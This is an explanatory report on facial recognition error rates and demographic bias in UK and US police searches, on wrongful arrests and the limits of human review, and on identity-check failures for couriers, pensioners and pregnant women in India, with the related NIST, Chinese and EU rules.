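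The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports that over 99% of people were found at the operational setting. NPL measured 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. At every threshold from 0.80 down to 0.70, NPL found much higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people than for white people, although the Home Office describes the bias at the operational setting as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

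### The replacement

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national search service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same photos. Every pair of photos of the same person scored at least 3,981, and no pair showing different people scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone and returned no strangers, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

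To see how the two algorithms treat each group when they do make mistakes, they need thresholds that give a similar overall FPIR:

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's error rate is about 3.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, compared with about 100 times for Cognitec. This is strong evidence that large differences between groups come from particular algorithms and that developers can reduce them.

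The perfect result at thresholds between the two ranges applies to recent, clear photos of people whose faces hadn't changed. An old custody photo or a blurred probe lowers same-person scores. If every same-person score fell by about 4,200 points, a threshold of 3,500 would have the same effect on those scores as a threshold of 7,727 without the loss. At 7,727, NPL found that Idemia's software matched 98.3% of Asian men but only 90.2% of Black women. With a loss of about 5,100 points, the rates would be 97.2% and 82.0%. NPL didn't test older photos, so nobody knows how many years of ageing would lower scores that much, but the gap between groups is likely to reappear as faces change.

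### What "not statistically significant" means

NPL treats a system as equitable if the groups' results don't differ, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it has no real consequence for the people concerned. NPL counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A test with fewer volunteers is more likely to miss a real difference, which makes the second condition easier to meet. NPL acknowledges that differences would have been harder to detect with fewer than its 401 volunteers.

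At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers. The test across the three ethnic groups gave a p-value of 0.088, meaning that if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 8.8% of the time, so NPL did not consider them significant. But given the standard errors, the true gap between Black and white people could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about six percentage points. At the upper end of that range, the rate for Black people would be almost three times the rate for white people.

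The choice of statistical test also affects whether a difference counts as significant. For false positives in the Cognitec study, NPL compared women and men directly within each ethnic group. For Idemia, it ran a single test across all six groups of sex and ethnicity, which gave a p-value of 0.068. Comparing Idemia's rates for Black women (9.1%) and Black men (3.6%) directly, as NPL did for Cognitec, gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as significant. Starting with a single test is a sensible precaution, because checking many pairs will eventually turn up a difference by chance, but NPL didn't hold the two algorithms to quite the same standard.

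A result of zero errors also doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. The 60 Black women in the test account for roughly 590 of the searches for absent people. If none of 590 independent searches returns a stranger, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one in 200. Each woman was searched for about ten times, so the searches weren't independent and the uncertainty is larger. A tester would need roughly 8,000 independent searches for each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of one in 1,000 and three in 1,000.

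NPL's test can rule out a gap as large as Cognitec's at a similar setting, but not a twofold or threefold gap when errors are rare. NIST's billion comparisons can detect a gap that small, although they use different photos and usually a different version of the software.

### The argument over settings and versions

The government bases its case on the new algorithm and on human checks. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) correctly says that Idemia's software has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. The department also points out that a trained operator and an investigator must both review any match. NPL did not test whether those reviews remove the bias.

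Cognitec responded that police tested and used old software. The database runs version 5.5, from 2020, while the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, the false match rate of Cognitec's software for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst group, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024, which is still one false match in 200 comparisons. Version 5.9 uses a different algorithm from the one submitted in 2024, and the company says it is better still.

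Customers don't always upgrade, though. Police in the Australian state of New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without updating it.

Critics in Britain object mainly to how police and the Home Office handled the problem. The deputy head of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. It found no evidence of harm in any individual case but called that "more by luck than design". Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, criticised police for continuing to use a system they knew to be biased.

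The critics have the stronger argument about the old system. Their concern also applies to the new one, because the Home Office treats later changes to the system's settings as operational policy for police to decide. Police used this freedom in 2024 to lower the threshold within a month of raising it. NPL's finding of no variation applies only within a particular range of thresholds, and the public can't tell whether police are staying within that range unless police publish the threshold they use.

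The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm used for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

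## Searches after a crime: candidate lists, human reviewers and wrongful arrests

A false match on a candidate list causes harm only when people act on it. An operator has to pick the face from the list, an investigator has to decide that the person could be the offender, and often a witness has to agree. In the known wrongful arrests, these checks failed one after another. In one case, police arrested a heavily pregnant woman even though the offender was not heavily pregnant.

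### From a recorded image to a suspect

Investigators have to search with whatever image of the suspect they have, and even a modest drop in image quality makes face recognition much less accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the algorithm that did best at matching mugshots missed the right person about once in 500 tries, but about once in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos. Images from a crime can be worse than kiosk photos, which show someone standing in front of the camera. Police wrongly arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after finding him through a search that used a grainy image of a hooded and partly hidden face.

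When a probe image is too poor to give results, an investigator may try to improve on it. One American detective got no results from a blurred surveillance image but thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. The detective searched with a photo of Harrelson instead, which could only find people who resembled the actor.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains that the operator can normally set both the length of the candidate list and the threshold. Without a threshold, at least 49 of the faces on a list of 50 belong to people other than the one being sought, if each person appears in the gallery once.

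Custody photos in the gallery can be old, and some were poor to begin with. Biometric Update reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for forensic face recognition. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the Police National Database also includes many people who were never charged. A lookalike on the candidate list may therefore have no criminal record.

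In Britain, the operator who runs the search passes any match on to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. New York's police have a unit that can refuse unsuitable probe images, reviews the matches and keeps records of the searches. In some other parts of the United States, investigating officers have reportedly used the software directly and without supervision, so the officer looking for a suspect also judged the likeness.

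### Why a bigger gallery holds closer lookalikes

The best-scoring stranger in a gallery scores higher as the gallery grows, because each extra person is another chance of a close resemblance. The invented example from earlier sections shows how much this matters. In the table, the typical best score of a stranger is the threshold at which the false positive identification rate would be 50%. The right person's score averages 0.70 for a good photo of an unchanged face and 0.52 for a street image of a changed one. The last two columns show how often the right person would score below the typical best stranger:

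| People in the gallery | Typical best score of a stranger | Right person scores lower: good photo, unchanged face | Right person scores lower: street image, changed face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 1 million | 0.53 | 2% | 56% |
| 19 million | 0.59 | 8% | 80% |

A larger gallery does little harm when the photo is good, but when the photo is poor and the face has changed, a search of a gallery the size of the Police National Database usually ranks a stranger above the right person. These results come from invented curves, and good commercial algorithms tell people apart better than the curves imply. Even the old Cognitec software nearly always ranked the right person first, though with sharp, recent photos and a much smaller gallery.

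The table also assumes that the offender is in the gallery. An offender the police have never arrested isn't in a custody database, so every face on the list belongs to a stranger. In the example, the highest-scoring stranger among 19 million scores about 0.59, higher than the right person's average on a bad image. If half of all offenders were in the gallery, the top candidate would be the offender in only about one search in ten.

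### The Nijeer Parks search, replayed

Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a search returned his photo for a crime that someone else had committed. Grother and colleagues later repeated the search with newer algorithms. They added a photo of Parks to a gallery of 12 million people, then searched it with the photo of the real suspect and with a photo of Parks taken after his exoneration.

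| Result | Score | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Parks ranked first | high | 10 |
| Parks ranked first | weak | 5 |
| Parks ranked eighth | weak | 1 |

The slide doesn't show which photo produced which result, but the high scores almost certainly come from Parks's own later photo and the low ones from the suspect's. If the same ten algorithms ran both searches, four of them did not return Parks at a rank worth reporting when given the suspect's photo.

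Someone has to rank first in a search, and in a gallery of 12 million that person will often look very much like the suspect. A first-place match is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem to a detective. Five algorithms that agree don't provide five independent pieces of evidence, because they all respond to the same resemblance between two men. The software cannot show where Parks was at the time of the crime.

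The scores were more informative than the ranks. With a suitable score threshold, the search would have returned Parks for his own photo and nobody for the suspect's. Similarly, when Grother's team searched a gallery of 12 million mugshots with a photo of the sister of Mei Ngan, one of the NIST researchers, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, but all gave her a weak score.

The top candidate can be the right person even when the score is low, as happened in one of Grother's searches for his own 2004 portrait. A threshold that protects people like Parks would therefore also discard some true leads, mostly from poor images or changed faces. Investigators who don't use a threshold keep those leads, but they depend on the people who review the list.

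A threshold needs to be chosen with care. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Amazon's Rekognition software on members of Congress at the default threshold of 80, and it matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon answered that it recommended 99 for police work and that the mix of people in the ACLU's gallery might explain why so many of the false matches were people of colour. Both sides had a point, but police officers who install the software without changing the threshold will be using the default.

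### What people can see in two photos

Most people easily recognise a friend in a dim, blurred photo. Comparing two photos of strangers is a different and much harder task, and people probably overestimate how well they can do it because they recognise friends so easily.

The best-known test is *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Super-recognizers, and Machines* (2018), by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues. It compared trained forensic examiners, facial reviewers, and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone rates a random pair of photos of one person as more alike than a random pair of photos of two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.0.

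Grother and colleagues sum up the results as "variable and poor". As groups, the examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers did about equally well, within the limits of chance, but accuracy varied widely inside each group. Four of the groups tested included people with perfect scores. A police force therefore can't judge a reviewer's accuracy by job title and would have to test each one. In 2024, Grother's colleagues were recruiting for a further test of how accurately professionals compare Black and white faces. People are generally better at recognising faces of their own race, so a reviewer may be weakest on some of the groups for whom the software returns the most false matches.

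A reviewer's small error rate per face adds up over a long list. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 2% of strangers and looks at a list of eight, none of whom is the offender. The chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.98^8, or 15%. At an error rate of 10%, the chance is 57%. These error rates are invented, and the faces on a real list are harder to tell from the offender's than random strangers' faces are, because the software picked them for their likeness.

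The Federation of American Scientists disputes a commentator's claim that it is "stunningly easy" to write rules that remove most of the software's discriminatory effect, for example by requiring extra confirmation of every match. It points out that the software tends to fail on the pairs of faces that people also find hard, and that studies show people miss many of its mistakes. Some research finds that combining the software's result with a weaker human judgement is less accurate than using the software alone.

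A simple calculation shows how adding a human's opinion can increase errors. Suppose the software's average scores for same-person and different-person pairs are 4 standard deviations apart, and a human's average ratings are only 1 apart. If the two make independent mistakes and a police force gives them equal weight, the combined ratings are (4 + 1) ÷ √2 = 3.5 apart. With the cut-off halfway between the two groups, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 3.8%. A human whose ratings are 3 apart would instead cut it to 0.7%. So the second opinion helps if the human is nearly as good as the software, or if the force gives a weaker opinion less weight. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, which reduces the benefit further.

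A reviewer may also defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. The clearest record of this comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that gave its staff alerts about supposed shoplifters but did not teach them that the alerts could be wrong. Employees in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of the alerts, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Police officers have more training than shop staff, but a detective with no other leads has a stronger motive to believe the match.

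### Differences that reviewers explain away

Old photos make all of this harder, because a reviewer can dismiss differences as changes since the custody photo was taken. In experiments, people often fail to match two good photos of the same person when something like the hairstyle has changed, so a reviewer is right not to exclude a candidate just because the hair, beard or weight is different. But a reviewer who explains every difference as a change over time has almost no basis for rejecting a wrong match.

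Reviewers need to ask whether a difference between two photos could have arisen in the time between them. Hair can change in an afternoon and weight in months, while an adult's height hardly changes. A mole in the old photo that is missing from a sharp new one is strong evidence against a match, but its absence from a blurred image is not evidence either way, because the camera may not have recorded it. Sharp images therefore help to clear innocent people as well as to find guilty ones.

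A face recognition search selects candidates because their faces resemble the one in the image, so another person's opinion that a candidate looks like the suspect adds little. Height, build, location and phone records are more useful because the software didn't use them to select the candidate.

### Five arrests

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking after a false face recognition match. She was held for 11 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An old reference photo couldn't show her pregnancy, but officers could have worked out whether she was visibly pregnant on the day of the crime by comparing the date of the footage with the stage of her pregnancy.

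Trevis Williams became a suspect in New York through a face recognition search, and the victim then picked him out of a photo lineup. He was eight inches (20 centimetres) taller and 70 pounds (32 kilograms) heavier than the man she had first described. The difference in weight could be due to a bad estimate or a change over time, but witnesses seldom misjudge height by eight inches.

The lineup probably seemed like independent confirmation, but it was much weaker evidence than that. Suppose a witness picks the real offender out of a lineup 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time when police suspected him for reasons unrelated to his looks. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If software chose the innocent man because his face was one of the closest among millions, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds of guilt by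 only 1.5. These percentages are invented, but a pick is clearly weaker evidence when the suspect was chosen for his resemblance to the offender. A photo lineup also leaves out height, which was the detail that didn't fit.

A photo lineup also contributed to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, a year after a theft from a store. The police had no eyewitness, so they showed the surveillance video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photos. The video was poor and a shadow hid the thief's face, so the employee, like the software, could do little more than compare Williams with a bad picture. Officers did not check his alibi. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

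Gatlin was accused of a brutal attack on a security guard. Police steered the guard towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper, and they had no other evidence to support the match. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and took two years to clear his name.

In the case involving the longest distance, police arrested a Tennessee grandmother while she was babysitting four children and accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills and lost her home. A local gallery would not normally contain someone who lives several states away, but a very large one will, so investigators who search one need a reason other than the face to think that the person was in the area. Records of where she was at the time of the fraud could have cleared her before the arrest.

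### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. Most of those arrested were Black, which fits the higher rates of false matches for Black faces, although one of them, a grandmother from Tennessee, is white.

Nine is a minimum, because a case is listed only if somebody discovers that the software played a part. Police may tell a court that a witness identified the suspect without mentioning that a search had put the suspect in the lineup. People whose charges are dropped after a night in custody may never learn how the police found them, and may not want to publicise the arrest. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail would be counted as a correct identification. Dividing nine by the number of arrests that followed a search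 would therefore give an error rate too low to be meaningful.

It is also easier to count the cases in which face recognition helped than to measure its overall benefit. In the first five years that New York's police used it, face recognition led to 2,878 arrests, or about 11 a week. Police in New Delhi have used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In Britain, a man admitted burgling 79 properties after officers identified him with a retrospective search. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which the software identified people in minutes instead of about 14 days.

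These are real gains, and speed can matter a great deal when a suspect is dangerous. But New York's total counts arrests, not convictions, and it doesn't show how many of those people were guilty or how many the police would have caught anyway.

Police forces try to guard against errors with a rule that a match is only a lead. In New York, a possible match does not give officers legal grounds for an arrest, and the FBI requires a trained examiner to review every search and investigators to corroborate the result. The rule is sensible, and it would probably have been enough in Woodruff's case or the Tennessee grandmother's if the officers had looked for evidence that didn't fit. But New York already had its rule when its officers arrested Trevis Williams, and the lineup had given them corroboration of a sort. The rule should define corroboration and exclude further judgements of the same face.

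### What inspectors found in 2026

British police searched the national database 252,798 times in 2024. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that the police inspectorate for England and Wales had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search every suitable image before closing an investigation. This is appealing for burglaries and shop thefts that police would otherwise drop. But it also means that a larger share of searches happen in cases where every other line of inquiry has failed, so officers have the least evidence to check a match against.

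The same inspectorate then examined how local police forces and the National Crime Agency use these searches, after tests had revealed bias in the Cognitec software. It published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (Candelario, 2026), an article on the website of CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises them. Forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match and made too few other checks. Forces did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. They had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted.

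The missing records may be the most serious of these findings. In December 2025 the APCC said it knew of no case in which the biased software had harmed anyone, but a force can't find such a case if it doesn't record why it suspected someone. The lack of known wrongful arrests from retrospective searches in Britain is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

The 74% figure is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts every search in which the software returned somebody, right or wrong. Tests of the Cognitec software had already shown how often that can be the wrong person. The share is higher than the 56% that police chiefs recorded in 2024 before they briefly raised the threshold. Better images, a lower threshold or a different way of counting could explain the rise.

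The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data, and the Scottish police inspectorate reviewed 4,006 face recognition searches. Only 81 (2%) produced a positive match or a lead. Of those, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from the national database of child abuse images, where the software also helps officers identify victims and offenders. Police Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective searches.

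If the Scottish rate applied to all 291,341 searches, about 5,900 would have produced something useful, compared with roughly 216,000 that returned at least one face. That rate may well not apply, since many Scottish custody photos are poor and forces differ in what they search for. Still, the gap suggests that human reviewers may have to reject many strangers for each person they find. Forces in England and Wales could measure their own rate by recording the outcome of each possible match.

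The data protection regulator, the ICO, reached similar conclusions in August 2026 after auditing five forces. It supports responsible use of the technology and found some good practice, but said significant improvements were still needed. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, it demanded clear senior oversight of the staff who use the software, better training and records, and tighter control over where images come from and how long forces keep them.

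The five forces complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searches than in live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One likely reason is that the public sees less of retrospective searches. Forces put signs around live camera vans and publish a count of their alerts, but a person whose photo comes up in a retrospective search usually never knows.

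## Identity checks: when the right person is refused

Identity checks usually go wrong by refusing the right person, whereas police searches usually go wrong by pointing to a stranger. Nearly everyone who shows their face at an office door, in a bank's app or at a benefits counter is who they claim to be, so there are few impostors for the software to accept by mistake. Grother and colleagues give access control, staff attendance, border crossings and the dispensing of drugs as examples.

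NIST's lowest and highest false non-match rates (FNMRs) by country of birth, 0.16% and 0.54%, both look tiny. Suppose that a city's doors, apps and offices run 200,000 checks a day, and that 200 of these involve strangers using somebody else's identity. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10,000, the highest that NIST's guidelines allow:

| | FNMR of 0.16% | FNMR of 0.54% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine people refused | 320 a day | 1,080 a day |
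| Strangers accepted | one every 50 days | one every 50 days |

That makes about 117,000 refusals a year at the lower rate and 394,000 at the higher one. The harm they do depends on what happens next. A guard at a staffed door can look at someone's pass, but a courier whose app won't open loses the day's pay.

### Why the same people keep getting refused

A second attempt nearly always works when a blink or a shadow caused the refusal. It is less likely to help someone who has aged since enrolment or whose stored photo is too dark, because the system compares every attempt with that same photo, so their score is low each time.

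In the invented example (average same-person score 0.70, standard deviation 0.08, threshold 0.50), the FNMR was 0.6%. Suppose that most of the variation is between people, and that one person's scores vary from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of only 0.04:

| Person's own average score | Chance of refusal at each attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.58 | 2.3% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
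| 0.46 | 84% |

The overall FNMR is still 0.6%, but someone the system has just refused now has about a 29% chance of failing again on the next try. A change in appearance that lowers the score by 0.08 moves a person from the second row to the third, raising their refusal rate from one in 44 attempts to one in two. This isn't visible in the overall rate, which is the same whether everyone fails six times in 1,000 attempts or six people in 1,000 fail every time.

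### A courier's selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. The app asked couriers for a selfie, which Microsoft's software compared with the picture on their account. Couriers had to pass this check to get work, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. The app kept asking Manjang for new selfies, and in 2021 Uber removed him over "continued mismatches".

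Manjang, who is Black, said that his appearance had not changed (Guernsey Press, 2024). If so, the cause lay in the photos or the software. A dark profile picture could have lowered every score, but this is a guess because no one has published the scores.

Uber said that it had "robust human review" of such decisions, but that review did not stop it from removing Manjang. In October 2021 he brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). Uber tried to have the claim thrown out, but a judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in 2023. The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The law firm BCLP (2024) notes that a final hearing had been due that November, so no tribunal examined whether the software was racially biased.

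Uber took Manjang back, and he was still delivering for the company when he settled, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The EHRC and a drivers' union had paid for the case. A courier without such backing could have relied on little beyond Uber's own review.

### Facial differences and gender transition

In late 2024 a campaign group surveyed people with scars, birthmarks, craniofacial conditions and other facial differences. Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community* reports how often three kinds of check worked for those who had tried them:

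| Check | Never or only occasionally worked | Always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 35% | 27% |
| Bank apps and similar | 18% | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 22% | 19% |

People who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, and it has no comparison group to show how often e-gates fail for other travellers. The percentages therefore can't show how much worse the software works for people with facial differences. The individual accounts are more useful because they describe what failed. One person with a small, receding jaw could never finish setting up face unlock on a new phone, because it kept prompting them to raise their chin. Another covers birthmarks with makeup, and their phone doesn't recognise them without it. A third travels mostly while their passport is new, since their face may change too much before it expires.

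Some checks also ask for a movement, to prove that the camera is filming a live person and not a photo. Interface, an organisation that links businesses with universities, points out that people with scarring or Moebius syndrome, a condition that paralyses facial muscles, may be unable to blink when asked. They may then fail the check before the software compares any faces.

The survey also shows that the alternatives to face recognition are uneven. At an airport, an officer can check the passport, but one traveller expects remarks about their face every time and asks friends to stay close in case they need support. One bank's staff had to contact their head office to turn off face recognition for a locked-out customer. Another customer couldn't make transfers because their bank's app would not complete the face setup.

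There is less evidence about transgender people. One trans respondent said that a photo app had sorted their pictures into about five different people, partly because of changes such as a new haircut. A bank app that made the same mistake would refuse them. A trans person may also have a new name that doesn't match the old document, and an official who sees both a different face and a different name may suspect fraud.

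### Pensions in Rajasthan

India runs the largest scheme for which there are recent figures. About 1.34 billion people have an Aadhaar number, which is linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photo. In a face check, software compares a phone picture with the Aadhaar photo, which often dates from the person's first enrolment. In November 2025, almost 60% of the digital certificates that pensioners used to prove they were alive came from face checks, according to UIDAI (2025), the agency that runs Aadhaar.

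Pensioners in the state of Rajasthan must prove this every year. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) describes how Ghisi Devi, a former farm worker of about 90, tried to do so. Her fingers are too bent for a fingerprint scanner, and she has no phone linked to her Aadhaar number to receive a one-time code. An activist held up a phone in her dark room and asked her to blink, but she is hard of hearing and didn't follow. After several minutes of failures, her grandson carried her outside and set her down against a wall, where her face matched in the sunlight.

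Her old photo was evidently close enough, so the darkness and the blink test were probably to blame. The software would still have logged several failures. A local activist wondered whether other pensioners fail because their eyelids have drooped since they enrolled ten years ago. Both explanations are plausible, and the state's figures don't distinguish between them.

Between January and April 2025, 69.11% of face checks for the department that pays these pensions succeeded, compared with 76.27% of fingerprint checks. On one day in May, 390 of 747 face checks succeeded. Officials said that one person may make several attempts, so these are shares of attempts rather than of pensioners, and the 357 failures that day could have come from anywhere between a few dozen and 357 people. The state had tested its app on 15 to 20 people before releasing it, although the capital, Jaipur, alone has more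 than 600,000 pensioners.

Nationally, failures are rarer. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that about 20.3 million of 312 million biometric checks fail each month, or 6.5%. That figure covers fingerprint, iris and face checks, for banking as well as welfare.

### Food rations for pregnant women

Since July 2025, India has required face checks for the food rations it gives to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Pregnancy can change a face within months, and the reference photo may be years old. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, interviewed women whom the system had refused. Preeti, who was nine months pregnant and anaemic, had gone four months without rations because her face did not match a photo from before her marriage. She expected to fail again after the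 birth, when her face would change back.

Renu, 26, lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her photo showed her at 18. Officials struck her off the list. This also put her four-year-old son's meals and pre-school place at risk, because his record depends on hers.

The evidence suggests that the Google software Rizwan blames isn't causing these refusals. A researcher found Google's ML Kit in the app, but Google says ML Kit only detects faces and can't tell whose they are. Some other component must compare the photos, and no one has published that component's error rate for pregnant women.

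The government's figures look very different depending on the date and on what they count:

| Date | Group | Number | Share the ministry gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Received rations through face recognition | 27.9 million | 52.7% |
| June 2026 | Passed the identity and face check | about 42.8 million | 97.87% |

The December share doesn't match the ministry's total of 47.3 million people, because 27.9 million is 59% of that total. The software did not refuse all the others, since some centres in the state of Jharkhand had received no food for two months and some people may not have come.

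The June figure has the opposite weakness, because the 97.87% seems to count people who have ever passed, not the share of checks that succeed. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 932,322 of 43.7 million eligible people had not passed, and that the ministry told parliament beneficiaries need to complete the code and face match only once.

Striking people off also raises the pass rate, because they no longer count as eligible. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show "100% FRS completion" (FRS is the face recognition system) and to replace women who kept failing the check. The number of eligible people fell by 3.6 million between the two dates. Many of those no longer counted may have outgrown the scheme, but if a tenth had lost their place after failed checks, the share who couldn't pass would be 2.9%, not 2.1%. The ministry did not say how many people had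 missed food because of a failed check.

### Relatives and twins

An identity check can also accept the wrong person. Apple estimates that a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone by face, but warns that the chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike. Grother and colleagues compared photos of Mei Ngan and her sister one-to-one, and algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both accepted them as the same person. Fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high.

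The sisters' similarity score was weak evidence in the search of 12 million mugshots, because up to about six strangers in a gallery that size could match it. The same score is high enough to open a door where the system makes only one comparison.

Grother reports that 3.2% of US babies born in 2022 were twins or part of larger sets. Most twins are not identical, and fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, but even ordinary family resemblance can be enough to cause an error.

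Testers measure the false match rate with pairs of strangers, so it doesn't cover relatives, who are best placed to cheat. A brother or daughter may live in the same home and know the phone's code and where the documents are. Officials in Rajasthan don't trust one-time codes because a family might go on collecting a dead pensioner's money. A relative can also pass a check that asks the person to blink. A daughter of 65 might even look more like a photo of her mother at 75 than her mother does at 90. Lowering the threshold to help old people through would make such fraud easier.

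Even so, the system would refuse more genuine people than it let in impostors. If all 200 impostors in the example of 200,000 checks were siblings and the system accepted half of them, it would let in 100 impostors a day and refuse at least 320 genuine people.

### What American guidelines require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the rules for online US government services. When someone first proves their identity, a face check must wrongly accept no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors and wrongly refuse no more than 1 in 100 genuine applicants. Error rates for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone may be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. The operator must use the same threshold for every group, test the system in conditions close to real use, and publish the results.

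The 25% rule is much stricter than the overall limit. Suppose that half of a service's users had an FNMR of 0.16% and half had 0.54%. The average would be 0.35%, well within the 1% limit, which allows 2,000 refusals in 200,000 checks. But the 25% rule would limit each group to 0.44%, so the system would fail.

The companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers later logins. It sets the same limit on false matches but only recommends an FNMR below 5%, which would allow 10,000 refusals a day in the same example. The higher rate is acceptable because operators must always offer a method that doesn't use biometrics. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds between tries. In the invented example, the person refused 84% of the time has a 42% chance of failing the first five, so a rule meant to stop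 attackers also delays the genuine users who fail most often.

People refused at the first identity check get weaker help. Operators must provide an easy-to-find complaints process, but they are only advised to offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide when the software fails. Referees can accept evidence such as a change of name, which would help trans applicants. Operators must train and test referees every year, including on photos of relatives and twins. No rule covers the age of the reference photo, so people with old photos could fail far more often than others without the operator breaking the 25% rule.

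### What Chinese and European law require

China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. They require an impact assessment, explicit and informed consent, and registration by companies that handle large volumes of data, according to Biometric Update. Under Article 10, face recognition may not be the only method if another serves the same purpose, and anyone who doesn't consent to it must get another reasonable and convenient way to prove their identity. Other national rules can make exceptions. The Supreme People's Court had already told judges in 2021 to support residents who want a way to enter their housing complex without face recognition.

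In China, people have a right to an alternative if they refuse consent to face recognition, but failing the check does not in itself give them that right. A resident whose face no longer matches could withdraw consent and ask for a key card.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. For identity checks at doors and in apps, the usual exception is explicit consent, which is valid only if people can refuse without losing out. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, therefore expects operators who rely on consent to offer an alternative at no extra cost.

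Employers and public bodies find it hard to show that consent was free, because workers and pupils depend on them. Sweden fined a municipality in 2019 for taking school attendance by face recognition. Britain kept the GDPR's rules on consent after leaving the EU. In February 2024, its data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using faces and fingerprints to record the working hours of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not offered them a clear alternative.

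Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as cutting off their income. People can demand a human review and contest the outcome. Much depends on what counts as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of several drivers' dismissals for alleged fraud had been little more than symbolic. An employee who only confirms the software's result wouldn't satisfy the rule.

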